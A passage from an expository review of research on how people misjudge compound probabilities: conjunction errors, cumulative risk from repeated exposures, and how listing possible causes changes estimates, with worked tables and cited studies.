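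A second experiment, with 66 people and nine pairs, included sums in which some noise should be left over. For example, the estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B", minus the estimate for A, should come to 0 under probability theory, but the model predicts an average of *d*. Four sums of this type averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points. Two others, for which the model predicts 2*d*, averaged 48.7 and 52.7. This regularity is impressive, and the value of 0.25 for *d* comes from these averages.

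The cancelling sums were further from 0 the second time. The one above averaged −3.9, and another that should also have come to 0 averaged 3.8. Costello and Watts report a combined mean of −0.01, which is so small only because the two deviations offset each other.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies the three accounts to the same events. It assumes that a person who anchors starts from the stage probability (the lower one, if they differ) and moves halfway to the correct answer, that β is 0.8, and that *d* is 0.25.

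| Event | Correct answer | Anchoring | Averaging | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of seven 90% stages | 0.478 | 0.689 | 0.900 | 0.489 |
| At least one of seven 10% routes | 0.522 | 0.311 | 0.100 | 0.511 |
| Both of two stages, 50% and 80% | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.560 | 0.450 |
| All of three 12.6% stages | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.126 | 0.251 |
| At least one of two 10% routes | 0.190 | 0.145 | 0.100 | 0.345 |
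| Both of two 90% stages | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.900 | 0.655 |

The first two rows are Bar-Hillel's bets. Noise produces an error of only about one percentage point for each and leaves them in the right order, so it cannot explain why most of her subjects preferred the worse bet. Noise predicts by far the largest overestimate in the fourth row. With *d* at about 0.075, the model matches the average of 0.077 that Fischhoff's participants gave such chains, but it then predicts 0.18 for his chains with a true probability of 0.125, whereas people said 0.32. The model also predicts the same answer for a single spinner as for an equally likely chain, but people's answers differed greatly.

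These failures may be better evidence that the noise model has a limited scope than that it is false. Costello and Watts expect the process they describe to draw on frequencies that people have observed, as with the weather, but Bar-Hillel's and Fischhoff's subjects had no past chains to count.

In the last two rows, the accounts predict errors in opposite directions. Anchoring and averaging predict that people underestimate any many-route event and overestimate any chain. Noise predicts that people overestimate events with a probability below 50%, including unlikely many-route events, and underestimate events with a probability above 50%, including likely chains.

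Each side has tried to show that the other's account cannot be right. Costello and Watts argue that no rule of thumb would make people's errors cancel in the sum above, because only someone following probability theory could "know" that they should. But weighted averaging does exactly that if people use the same β for "and" and "or":

$$[\beta p_L + (1-\beta)p_H] + [(1-\beta)p_L + \beta p_H] = p_L + p_H$$

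In the earlier example, 0.56 + 0.74 and 0.5 + 0.8 both equal 1.30, so the cancellation is not evidence for noise over averaging.

The equation may not hold reliably. Fisk and colleagues tested a rearranged version of it separately for each of the 12 weather pairs from Costello and Watts' first experiment. It failed significantly for 5 of the 12 pairs, and for 2 of the 5 character sketches in Fisk and colleagues' other study. The noise and weighted-averaging models both predict that it holds, on average, for every pair. Fisk and colleagues concede, though, that with large enough random errors both models could produce results broadly like theirs.

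Another dispute is about who commits the conjunction fallacy most often. If noise causes it, people with the noisiest judgments should commit it most, whereas if averaging causes it, noise should make it rarer by sometimes pushing the estimate for "A and B" below the estimate for the less likely part. Costello and Watts found that people with a higher *d* committed more conjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.57. However, they calculated each person's *d* from the same answers in which they counted the fallacies, so someone who overestimates "A and B" for any reason will tend to have both a higher *d* and more fallacies.

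Nilsson and colleagues measured noise separately, by how much a student's answer changed when the same question came up again. In their first experiment, noise had almost no correlation with the rate of fallacies (−0.002 in one round and 0.084 in the other). In the second, the six students who committed the fallacy more than 90% of the time were also the most consistent, with an average correlation of 0.92 between their estimates in different rounds.

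That test targeted an earlier model of Costello's, in which people multiply noisy stage probabilities. The result is also a problem for the later model, because its basic version does not allow an expected fallacy rate above 50%. Costello and Watts point out that this limit depends on the simplifying assumption that people misread simple and compound events equally often. Dropping the assumption removes the limit, but it also lets the model fit a wider range of results.

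If noise causes the conjunction fallacy, averaging a person's repeated answers should make it rarer, but a 2009 study by Nilsson and others found that it became more common. Costello and Watts reply that people round their answers, so they often give "A" and "A and B" the same number, and a tie does not count as a fallacy. Averaging two answers breaks many of these ties. When Costello and Watts simulated the study with rounded answers, the fallacy rate rose from 16% in single answers to 19% in averaged ones.

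Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, dispute that noise can account for the fallacy, and add that even if it could, people's judgments would still be systematically biased. Fisk and colleagues describe a variation on the Linda problem that neither noise nor averaging easily explains. People are more likely to commit the fallacy with "bank teller and feminist" than with "bank teller and umbrella owner", even though Linda is probably more likely to own an umbrella than to be a feminist. Averaging predicts the opposite, because the more probable detail raises the average more. Noise also predicts the opposite, because if nearly every bank teller owns an umbrella, "bank teller" and "bank teller and umbrella owner" are almost equally probable, and random error will often reverse their order. The fallacy in stories like Linda's seems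 to depend on how strongly the description supports the added detail, and problems about marbles have no such description.

The most direct comparison uses average judgments. Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos (2018), in *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*, report such averages from two older studies, one of "and" and one of "or". The last two columns below are calculated from the average judgments of the two parts, first with β = 0.8 and then by the correct rule for independent events:

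| Question | Less likely part | More likely part | People's judgment of the compound | Weighted average | Correct rule, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| A or B | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| A or B | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| A or B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

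The weighted average is within 0.05 of people's judgments in every row. The last column is only a rough guide because not all the events were independent. But the "or" judgments are incoherent whether or not the events were independent, because all three are below the judgment for the more likely part alone.

The basic noise model cannot produce this pattern in averages, because it keeps the average estimates in the right order. Allowing more noise for compound events would improve the fit to the fifth and sixth rows by pulling the "or" estimate down towards one half. But it would worsen the fit to the fourth row, because it would pull the estimate up and people's answer of 0.27 was already too low. The noise account predicts that people will overestimate unlikely many-route events, whereas anchoring and averaging predict that people will underestimate them, as they did here.

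Busemeyer and colleagues prefer a fourth explanation. They use the mathematics of quantum theory, but not the idea that the brain is a quantum device, and drop the assumption that people judge both events against one common set of possibilities. Nilsson and colleagues point out that a theory of this type predicts conjunction fallacies only when one event makes the other seem more likely. The marble draws in their own study were independent, and students still committed the fallacy about half the time. They allow that the students may have imagined a connection, for example by letting the thought of one lucky draw affect how they judged the next.

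People do not always average. In the first study by Fisk and colleagues, 40 people judged how likely it was that a man called Tom was over 55, that he had had a heart attack, and that at least one of these was true. Their average estimates were 47%, 38% and 58%. A weighted average cannot be higher than both of its parts, so at least some of these people must have recognised that a second route adds to the total probability.

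Together, the results suggest that people use different methods in different situations. Someone who has lived through many cold and windy days can recall them, and noise in those memories may explain much of the error. Nilsson's students had watched single marbles but never a pair, so they had to work out an answer from the parts, and most did something close to averaging. A chain of events that has never happened is like the pair of marbles, because nobody has memories of the whole chain to count.

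## Repeated risks and the chance of at least one

Many-route events in daily life often involve one small risk that a person faces repeatedly, such as a crash on the drive to work or a flood in a house by a river. Psychologists use the term "cumulative risk" for the chance that the harm happens at least once.

In *Understanding cumulative risk*, McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009) describe a choice between two drugs for high blood pressure. Drug A has a 1% chance of causing a harmful side effect in a year, and Drug B has a 3% chance. If the risk *p* is the same in each of *n* years and the years are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Over ten years, that is $1 - 0.99^{10} = 0.096$ for Drug A and $1 - 0.97^{10} = 0.263$ for Drug B, so the gap between the drugs grows from 2 percentage points to about 17. By the same formula, a house with a 1% yearly chance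 of flooding has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage. A constant yearly risk of an AI catastrophe would accumulate in the same way.

The assumption of independence matters a lot here. Suppose that 3% of people have an inherited trait that makes Drug B harm them within the first year, and that everyone else can take it safely for life. The ten-year risk is then still 3%. So someone who gives the one-year figure as the ten-year risk may be assuming something different about the drug rather than making an arithmetic mistake.

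### Two opposite mistakes

In 1997 J. K. Doyle published four studies of such judgments, which McCloy and colleagues summarise. In one scenario, people learned that a natural hazard had a 0.5% chance of hitting their house in a year. They estimated the chance of at least one hit, or of no hits, over periods of up to 50 years. Other scenarios concerned contraceptive failure over periods of up to 25 years.

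Some participants did not realise that the chance of at least one occurrence rises steadily with time (16% for natural hazards and 28% for contraceptives). More did not realise that the chance of avoiding the event keeps falling (25% and 50%). Most of this second group either gave the one-year probability for every period or thought the chance of avoiding the event would rise.

Most of Doyle's participants calculated their answers, but none of them used the correct rule. The most common way to estimate the chance of at least one event was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years. Some participants kept using this method even when their estimates passed 100%, while others abandoned it at that point.

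As with the marbles, the sum counts repeated events more than once, so it gives the expected number of harmful events. If 100 people take Drug B for ten years, they can expect about 30 episodes of the side effect between them, but only about 26 people will have any. The table compares the two mistakes with the correct answer:

| Yearly risk | Years | Repeating the yearly risk | Correct answer | Adding |
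|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.5% | 22% | 25% |
| 1% | 10 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 3% | 10 | 3% | 26% | 30% |
| 30% | 3 | 30% | 66% | 90% |
| 10% | 15 | 10% | 79% | 150% |

Repeating the yearly risk as the answer for the whole period always underestimates the chance of at least one event, and adding up the yearly risks always overestimates it, though often only slightly. People who added calculated their estimates rather than judging the event as a whole.

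### Keeping track of who is still at risk

McCloy and colleagues thought people would do better if they focused at each step on those who had escaped harm so far. In their first experiment, 37 people at Trinity College Dublin, most of them undergraduates, solved three problems with pencil and paper. The problems were about a contraceptive that failed 10% of women each year, a fictional fruit that made 20% of people ill with each portion, and an eye infection that struck 30% of a village each year.

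All participants worked through three years or portions one at a time, starting with 1,000 people. They estimated how many would escape harm at each step, then how many would escape all three times and how many would suffer harm at least once. The questions about the second and third steps referred to all 1,000 people for one group, and only to those who had escaped so far for the other. In the infection problem, the number who have escaped so far falls from 1,000 to 700, 490 and finally 343, so 657 people catch the infection at least once.

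People who read the second wording got an average of 22.0 of their 24 answers right, compared with 15.4 for the others. On the three questions about harm happening at least once, they averaged 2.1 correct answers, compared with 1.1.

The experiment also tested whether people do better with frequencies than with percentages, as some psychologists had argued. Half of each group read that "30 out of every 100 people" became ill, and the other half read that the probability was 30%. Frequencies did not reliably help. People given frequencies averaged 18.3 correct answers, compared with 19.3 for those given percentages. However, each of the four combinations of wording had only nine or ten participants. Everyone also had to answer in numbers of people, so the percentage group had to think in frequencies too, which may have hidden any benefit.

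The participants' rough work showed how they went wrong. In 19% of the problems they subtracted the same number of people each time, so the number of healthy villagers fell from 1,000 to 700, 400 and 100. In another 14% they left the number at 700. The first method gives 900 infections and the second gives 300, while the correct number is 657. If 19 people used the first method and 14 the second, their average answer would be 645, which is close to correct even though each person's answer would be off by at least 24 percentage points.

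In a second experiment, 58 students worked on only the fruit problem and were asked at each step how many people would fall ill for the first time. The correct numbers are 200, 160 and 128, or 488 in total. Of the 31 students whose questions pointed them to the people still unharmed, 18 reached the right total, compared with about a quarter of the other students. The remaining 13 got it wrong even though they worked with whole numbers and one portion at a time. Students also had more trouble counting new illnesses than participants in the first experiment had counting people who stayed well.

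McCloy and colleagues make a mistake themselves on a related problem, three turns of Russian roulette with bullets in two of the six chambers. They count 15 possible sequences, 7 of which end in death, and give the risk as 7/15, or 47%, but the sequences are not equally likely. If the player spins the cylinder before every turn, the chance of surviving all three is $(2/3)^3 = 8/27$, so the risk of death is 19/27, or 70%. Stopping the game at the first death does not change this risk.

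### When the repeated event is a good one

People can also fail to see how good odds build up over many steps. Gneezy (1996), in *Probability Judgements in Multi-Stage Problems*, studied random walks with positive drift, in which a quantity moves at random at each step but tends to rise. Participants knew the odds for each step but judged the long-run odds to be similar, and so underestimated the chance of eventual success.

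A simple game illustrates the problem. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a player wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The chance of being ahead is 60% after one toss, but it grows as the tosses continue:

| Tosses | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

As with the two drugs, repetition moves the true probability of finishing ahead after 101 tosses far from the probability for a single toss, and someone who stays near the single-toss figure will guess too low. Finishing ahead is not strictly a many-route event with each toss as a route, because one win is not enough. It is also not a chain, because the player can lose 50 tosses and still finish ahead.

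Wishful thinking cannot be the whole reason people underestimate accumulated harm. It might lead a homeowner to play down the risk of a flood, but it would also lead a gambler to overestimate the chance of finishing ahead, and Gneezy's participants underestimated that chance.

### Car crashes, floods and infections

In real life, people may never work out their cumulative risk, because each exposure seems too safe to think about. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein made this argument in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* about American drivers in the 1970s, few of whom wore seat belts. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, a driver would have about a 1% chance of being killed and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

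The researchers then split 79 people, mostly students, into two groups. One group saw the risks per trip and the other saw the risks over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to use seat belts more, while 10% of the single-trip group expected any change. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 78% in the lifetime group and 54% in the single-trip group. But the lifetime figures came with a statement in favour of seat belts and the single-trip figures with one against, so the figures may not explain the whole difference. The study also measured only what people intended to do.

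An earlier experiment by the same researchers and two others supports the idea that people disregard small probabilities. Participants in a farm-management game could insure against five hazards. The less likely hazards did more damage, so the average loss was the same for each. 73% of participants insured against a hazard with a 25% chance of happening, but only 33% insured against one that had a 0.2% chance and would have cost them the farm.

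People misjudge repeated risks in both directions. De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, found that people judging flood risk fell into two groups, one that severely underestimated the cumulative risk and one that moderately overestimated it. The two mistakes described above would produce this pattern. For a 1% yearly risk over 30 years, the correct answer is 26%, but repeating the yearly figure gives 1% and adding up the yearly figures gives 30%. The people who underestimated the risk also made riskier choices about it.

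Judgments about COVID-19 were similarly mixed. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* reports on an online quiz in which about 4,800 people guessed the risk of exposure at events of different sizes. Their guesses were only 2.5 percentage points too low on average, but there were large errors in both directions. Some of the error may have come from people's beliefs about how common the virus was, rather than from how they combined the risks.

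Materials meant to explain cumulative risk can contain the adding mistake. In *Narrative visualizations*, Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025) asked 1,592 Americans on the day before Thanksgiving in 2020 to estimate the risk that at least one person at a table of ten had COVID-19. Some participants then saw a step-by-step graphic about an invented community with a 4% infection rate. The graphic put the risk at a dinner for ten at 40%, which is the sum of ten 4% risks. If the guests' infections were independent, the chance of at least one infected guest would be $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or 34%. The 40% figure would be right only if no two infected people ever sat at the same table. Members of a household often infect each other and then eat together, which makes the chance lower than 34%.

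### Unprotected sex and pregnancy

Ela (2017), in *I Should Be Pregnant So Many Times by Now*, notes that young adults tend to overestimate the chance of pregnancy from having unprotected sex once and underestimate the chance over many occasions.

The first error may help to cause the second. Suppose the true chance of pregnancy is 3% each time a woman has unprotected sex, but she believes it is 50%. If she has unprotected sex five times without becoming pregnant, she will think a fertile woman had only a 3% chance of that result, and may conclude that she is infertile. At the true rate, a fertile woman has an 86% chance of not becoming pregnant after five times.

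Ela tested part of this idea with surveys from 756 young women in Michigan, who reported on their sex lives and contraception about once a week for up to 30 months. Every three months or so, they also estimated their chance of becoming pregnant if they had unprotected sex once or twice, or regularly for a year. Women who had used contraception inconsistently or not at all since their last estimate, and had not become pregnant, put the risk from a year of regular unprotected sex more than 10 percentage points lower than women who had used contraception consistently. Their estimates also tended to fall over that period, as the infertility explanation predicts. A small reduction can be reasonable, because not becoming pregnant is some evidence of low fertility, but it is a mistake to infer too much from a few such experiences.

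Bell and Gemmill (2021), in *Perceived likelihood of becoming pregnant and contraceptive use*, analysed surveys of women in Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and the Indian state of Rajasthan. The women said whether they would become pregnant if they had sex without contraception once, and if they did so regularly for a year. They could answer "definitely yes", "maybe yes", "maybe no" or "definitely no". The table shows the share who chose one of the two "yes" answers:

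| Place | Women | After having sex once | After a year of regular sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1,447 | 80% | 85% |
| Nigeria | 4,110 | 54% | 76% |
| Rajasthan | 1,994 | 55% | 77% |

The shares rise little, even though the second question mentioned sex twice a week, or about 104 times a year. If each occasion carried an independent 3% risk, the chance of pregnancy over the year would be about 96%. The true figure would be lower because some couples are less fertile, but it would still be far above 3%.

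In all three places, women who thought pregnancy less likely were less likely to use contraception, and the link was stronger for beliefs about the yearly risk than for beliefs about the risk from a single occasion. For *Attitudes toward unprotected intercourse and risk of pregnancy among women seeking abortion*, Foster, Higgins and colleagues (2012) surveyed 562 women at six American clinics, who reported having unprotected sex an average of 18 times before they conceived. Those who underestimated the risk of conception were more willing to have unprotected sex again in the next three months. Neither study can show that the belief caused the behaviour, since women who avoid contraception for other reasons may also persuade themselves that the risk is low.

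### When people guess too low or too high

The size of each risk affects which mistakes people make. They may ignore a very small risk, as many drivers did, and so underestimate its cumulative effect however often they face it. If they add tiny risks together, they will usually be close to the truth. Adding 40,000 trips at 1 in 3.5 million gives 1.14%, and the correct rule gives the same figure when rounded. Adding is much less accurate for larger risks, because the same person is more likely to suffer the harm twice. People may also overestimate a single risk when they have to guess its size, as young adults do with pregnancy. This can raise their estimate for a few exposures even if they add too little for each further exposure.

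Both common mistakes get worse with more repetitions. If the risk is 3% a year, repeating the yearly figure gives an estimate that is 23 points too low after 10 years and 75 points too low after 50. Adding the yearly risks gives an estimate only 4 points too high after 10 years, but after 50 years the sum is 150%, while the correct answer is 78%. A group's average error therefore depends on both the risk and how many people use each method. These results apply to repeated exposure to one hazard. Lists of different causes can have other effects, including lower estimates, as *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes.

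The question and the response scale also affect what the answers show. Because the scale ends at 0% and 100%, careless answers will tend to overestimate small cumulative risks and underestimate large ones, much as in the noise model, even when people understand how risks accumulate. A slider that stops at 100% also rules out answers above 100%, the most obvious sign that someone is adding the risks. With verbal answers, a woman can say "maybe yes" about both a single occasion and a whole year while believing that the second risk is many times greater. Adding is the correct method when people are asked for the expected number of harmful events, a question that Fischhoff's participants answered well for single spinners.

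## What happens when the routes are listed

A house can burn down because of faulty wiring, a dropped cigarette, lightning or arson. Someone estimating the chance of a fire may think of only one or two of these causes, while someone who reads the full list will consider all four. Lists like this usually raise people's estimates, which can correct the underestimate of an event with many routes or produce an overestimate. But if each cause is listed with its own small percentage, the list can make the whole event seem less likely.

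### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" cover the same deaths, but people may judge the longer description more probable. Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for replacing a general description with a list of the specific ways the event can happen.

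Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write the rule for unpacking in terms of support, the strength of the evidence that a person sees for a description:

$$s(H) \le s(H_a \text{ or } H_s) \le s(H_a) + s(H_s)$$

where *H* is homicide, $H_a$ is homicide by an acquaintance and $H_s$ is homicide by a stranger. Naming the two kinds of homicide generally adds support, and asking about each kind separately generally adds more.

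The 1994 theory held that when the routes are listed, the support for the whole list equals the sum of the support for each route. Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this in 1997, allowing the list to get less support than that sum. Their explanation, as *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) describes it, was anchoring. Someone judging the chance that a student majors in chemistry or biology starts with the estimate for one subject and adds too little for the other.

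The probabilities people give to the parts of an event add up to more than the probability they give to the whole, a finding called subadditivity. In one experiment by Koehler and colleagues, 115 Stanford students and staff judged how likely various invented students were to have each possible major, knowing only one course that each student had taken. The major had to be economics, political science, psychology or sociology, so the four probabilities should have summed to 1. The researchers scattered the questions through the task, which made the sum hard to notice. The sum was greater than 1 for 108 of the 115 people.

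On the theory's account, a person judging the chance of economics compares it with "not economics", a vague description that gets less support than the other three majors would get separately. Suppose it gets a fraction *w* of their combined support. If there are *n* possible majors and the evidence supports them all equally, the total is

$$T = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)w}$$

With four majors and *w* = 0.5, people give each major 40%, for a total of 160%. With ten majors, the total is 182%. With only two, "not economics" just means the other major, so nothing is discounted and the total is 100%.

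The totals also depended on which course the student had taken. They were higher for statistics or Western civilization, which other students rated as closely related to the four majors, than for French literature or modern physics. People seemed to treat a statistics course as evidence for every major at once, although one major can become more probable only if another becomes less so. *Support Theory* also reports weaker subadditivity when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities.

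### A diagram with missing branches

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to show how a system can fail. In *Fault Trees*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) tested what happens when some branches are missing. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for all other problems, while two shorter versions left out three of the named branches. People imagined 100 delays caused by a car not starting and divided them among the branches shown.

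Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average percentages:

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Starting system, ignition and mischief missing (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine missing (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
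| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "Other" if people had allowed fully for the missing branches | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

People who saw a shorter tree should have moved the share of the missing branches into "all other problems", but they mostly gave it to the branches still on the page. The share given to "all other problems" rose by only 16% of the amount it should have in one group and 28% in the second.

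The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were left out, the mechanics' "other" category rose from 6.0% to 21.5%, when it should have reached 44.1%. They made about 41% of the necessary adjustment, compared with 16% for ordinary people who saw the same shortened tree, although Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. The groups were small (13 and 16 mechanics), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who know more about a subject are less biased by missing branches, though they still adjust too little.

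Because the percentages had to sum to 100, they show how people divided up the failures but not how likely people thought a failure was. In a second study, people judged that likelihood directly, and those who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than those who saw the full tree did.

A reader might reasonably assume that the diagram included the most common causes. The instructions warned only that the named categories probably did not cover everything, and did not indicate how much was missing. However, Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they showed it as two branches. Splitting a branch adds no new cause, so part of the effect seems to come from how many places a cause takes up on the page.

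### Doctors and forecasters

Doctors overlook unlisted possibilities too, even familiar ones. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half did the same with a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All knew their figures should add up to 100%.

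With the short list, doctors gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. With the long list, they gave the same possibilities a total of 69%, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Every doctor knows that appendicitis causes pain in that part of the body, so ignorance does not explain the lower figure on the short list.

Listing more possibilities can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a CT scan of her head. When it also named four other conditions, 32% did.

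In another of their experiments, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, and exactly one of the four had to happen:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
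| Total | 164% |

When the researchers gave the case to medical students with only two options, one group put the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay at 78% and another put the chance of dying there at 21%, for a total of 99%. So people do not simply overestimate whatever a researcher asks about. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, estimates for several possible diagnoses summed to more than 100% in all three cases. The excess was larger for longer lists and appeared whether people answered in words or numbers.

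Political forecasters have the same problem. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes tended to sum to well over 100%. The effect was stronger among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory and were generally the better forecasters. Their readiness to take many possibilities seriously seems to have inflated their estimates. Koehler and colleagues cite similar results for options traders, whose job depends on judging uncertain prices.

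Random error can also push a total above 100%. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* describes a model in which people call a limited number of cases to mind and then move the resulting estimate towards the middle of the scale. On average this has the same effect as the noise model of Costello and Watts, turning a probability *P* into an estimate of $(1-2d)P + d$. If *M* mutually exclusive outcomes cover every possibility, their estimates will sum to

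$$T = 1 + (M-2)d$$

With two outcomes there is no excess over 100%, and each further outcome adds *d*. For estimates of four outcomes to total 164%, as the physicians' did, *d* would have to be 0.32. No average estimate could then be lower than 32%. But the physicians put the chance of dying in hospital at 14%, so the same amount of noise in every judgment cannot explain both figures.

### Lists that lower the estimate

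Extra detail can make an event seem less likely rather than more likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which it often did, especially when people could already think of the details easily. A longer description is harder to take in, and people seem to treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

*Memory and Probability* suggests why lists sometimes help. People recall cases by their similarity to a cue, and "other causes of death" is a poor cue because the deaths it covers have little in common. Adding "cancer" and "heart attack" makes many of those deaths easier to recall, so the estimate rises. By the same reasoning, a list of weak examples might not help much. "Death from asthma, flu or some other natural cause" could even draw attention away from heart disease and cancer, which kill far more people.

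The same paper uses this account to explain why people overestimate unlikely events when asked about them and neglect them otherwise. Listing ten rare causes might therefore stop people from neglecting them but lead people to overestimate each one.

### Routes with percentages attached

In the experiments described so far, people had to estimate the probabilities themselves. Karmarkar and Kupor gave people the probabilities and found something different. In one of their scenarios, every person has a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes a bacterial infection. One group read that all of this risk came from a single type of flea. Another group read a list of seven types, each responsible for about 8%. Both groups then used an unnumbered slider, from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", to rate how likely people were to get the infection.

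The risk was 58% in both versions, but people who saw the seven smaller figures rated it less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor called this the unlikelihood effect and reported it in 13 experiments. They suggested that each low number makes people think the outcome is unlikely. The effect also occurs with good outcomes such as winning a prize, according to Rady News' *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers* (2022), so a wish to play down danger cannot fully explain it.

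Ingendahl and colleagues suspected that a minority of people were doing the arithmetic wrong. The correct answer for the seven fleas is the sum of the figures, 58%. Someone who averages them, as many people do with the stages of a chain, gets 8.3%. Someone who thinks the 8% applies only to the 58% of people who are bitten gets less than 5%. A few such answers can lower the group's average a lot. If 80% of people answer 58 and the other 20% answer 8, the average is 48, even though the list didn't change the answers of four people in five.

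Their reanalysis of the original data supported this suspicion. In eight of the experiments, most people who saw the list gave answers near the correct value, while a small, separate group gave answers far below it. In most experiments, the list made a large difference to the lowest 10% to 30% of answers and little or none to the higher ones. They also noticed that in five experiments the people who saw the list never saw the total.

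They then ran six preregistered experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people judged the flea scenario and explained their answers. Of those who saw one figure, 84% mentioned the 58% total, compared with 61% of those who saw seven. The unlikelihood effect was large among people who did not mention the total and absent among those who did. It was also much larger among the 47 people who at least one of two coders thought had misunderstood the task, based on their explanations. These people may have made up their explanations afterwards to justify a low answer, so the other five experiments tested whether helping people with the numbers would reduce the effect.

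Two kinds of help were tried. Some people saw a pie chart of the separate risks. Others first solved a similar problem, such as adding up the shares of a town's residents who owned each make of car. The table gives the difference between the single-figure group and the list group in standard deviations, so 0 means that the list had no effect:

| Scenario | No help | Pie chart | Practice problem |
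|---|---|---|---|
| 58% risk from seven types of flea | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 96% risk through 21 proteins | 1.39 | 0.87 | – |
| 86% risk from two types of pollen | 0.85 | – | 0.37 |

In the flea scenario, help with the numbers removed most or all of the effect. The small effect that remained with the pie chart disappeared when the researchers excluded people who could not remember the total. In a supplementary experiment, they asked separately about infection from "a specific flea" and from "any type of flea". The list greatly lowered answers about a specific flea but did not affect answers about any flea. Some people in the original experiments may therefore have answered about a specific flea, which was not what the researchers meant to ask.

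The other two scenarios are harder to explain this way. With the proteins, nobody in the list group saw the total, and only eight of them could give it exactly, which would have required adding 21 numbers. With the pollens, however, everyone read that the risk was 86%, and the list contained only two figures, 46% and 40%. The effect remained after the researchers excluded people who had forgotten the total or failed the practice problem.

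Low numbers may make some people think that something is unlikely, as Karmarkar and Kupor proposed. But in the experiment where people wrote down their thoughts, 77% reported no such thoughts. About 5% reported only such thoughts, and the effect disappeared when Ingendahl and colleagues excluded them.

The unlikelihood effect does not contradict support theory, because people do a different task with each kind of list. A list without numbers reminds people of causes, and they have to judge how much each one adds. When the list includes numbers, they only have to add them up, but some people add wrongly or stop paying attention to the total. We can't tell from either result what happens when people estimate each route themselves and then judge the overall probability with their own estimates in front of them.

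### Which estimate is wrong

If the parts add up to more than the whole, something is wrong, but subadditivity alone does not reveal where. Suppose an event can happen in three mutually exclusive ways, each with a true probability of 10%, so that its overall probability is 30%. These three people are all subadditive by 15 percentage points:

| | Estimate for each route | Sum of the routes | Estimate for the whole | What is wrong |
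|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 30% | 15% | The whole is too low |
| Ben | 15% | 45% | 30% | The routes are too high |
| Clara | 12.5% | 37.5% | 22.5% | Both |

Listing the routes would help Anna, who could add up her estimates and get the right answer. It would make Ben's answer worse, because his estimate for the whole was already correct.

Some of the experiments distinguish these cases. When the options cover every possibility, the true total is 100%, so if the estimates add up to more, people must have overestimated some of the parts. The students' majors, the heart attack and Tetlock's scenarios all meet this condition. Redelmeier and colleagues also compared the physicians' estimates with published survival data and found that all four groups had guessed too high. These results show that people can overestimate the parts, but not whether they would also have underestimated the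 whole, since nobody had to judge it.

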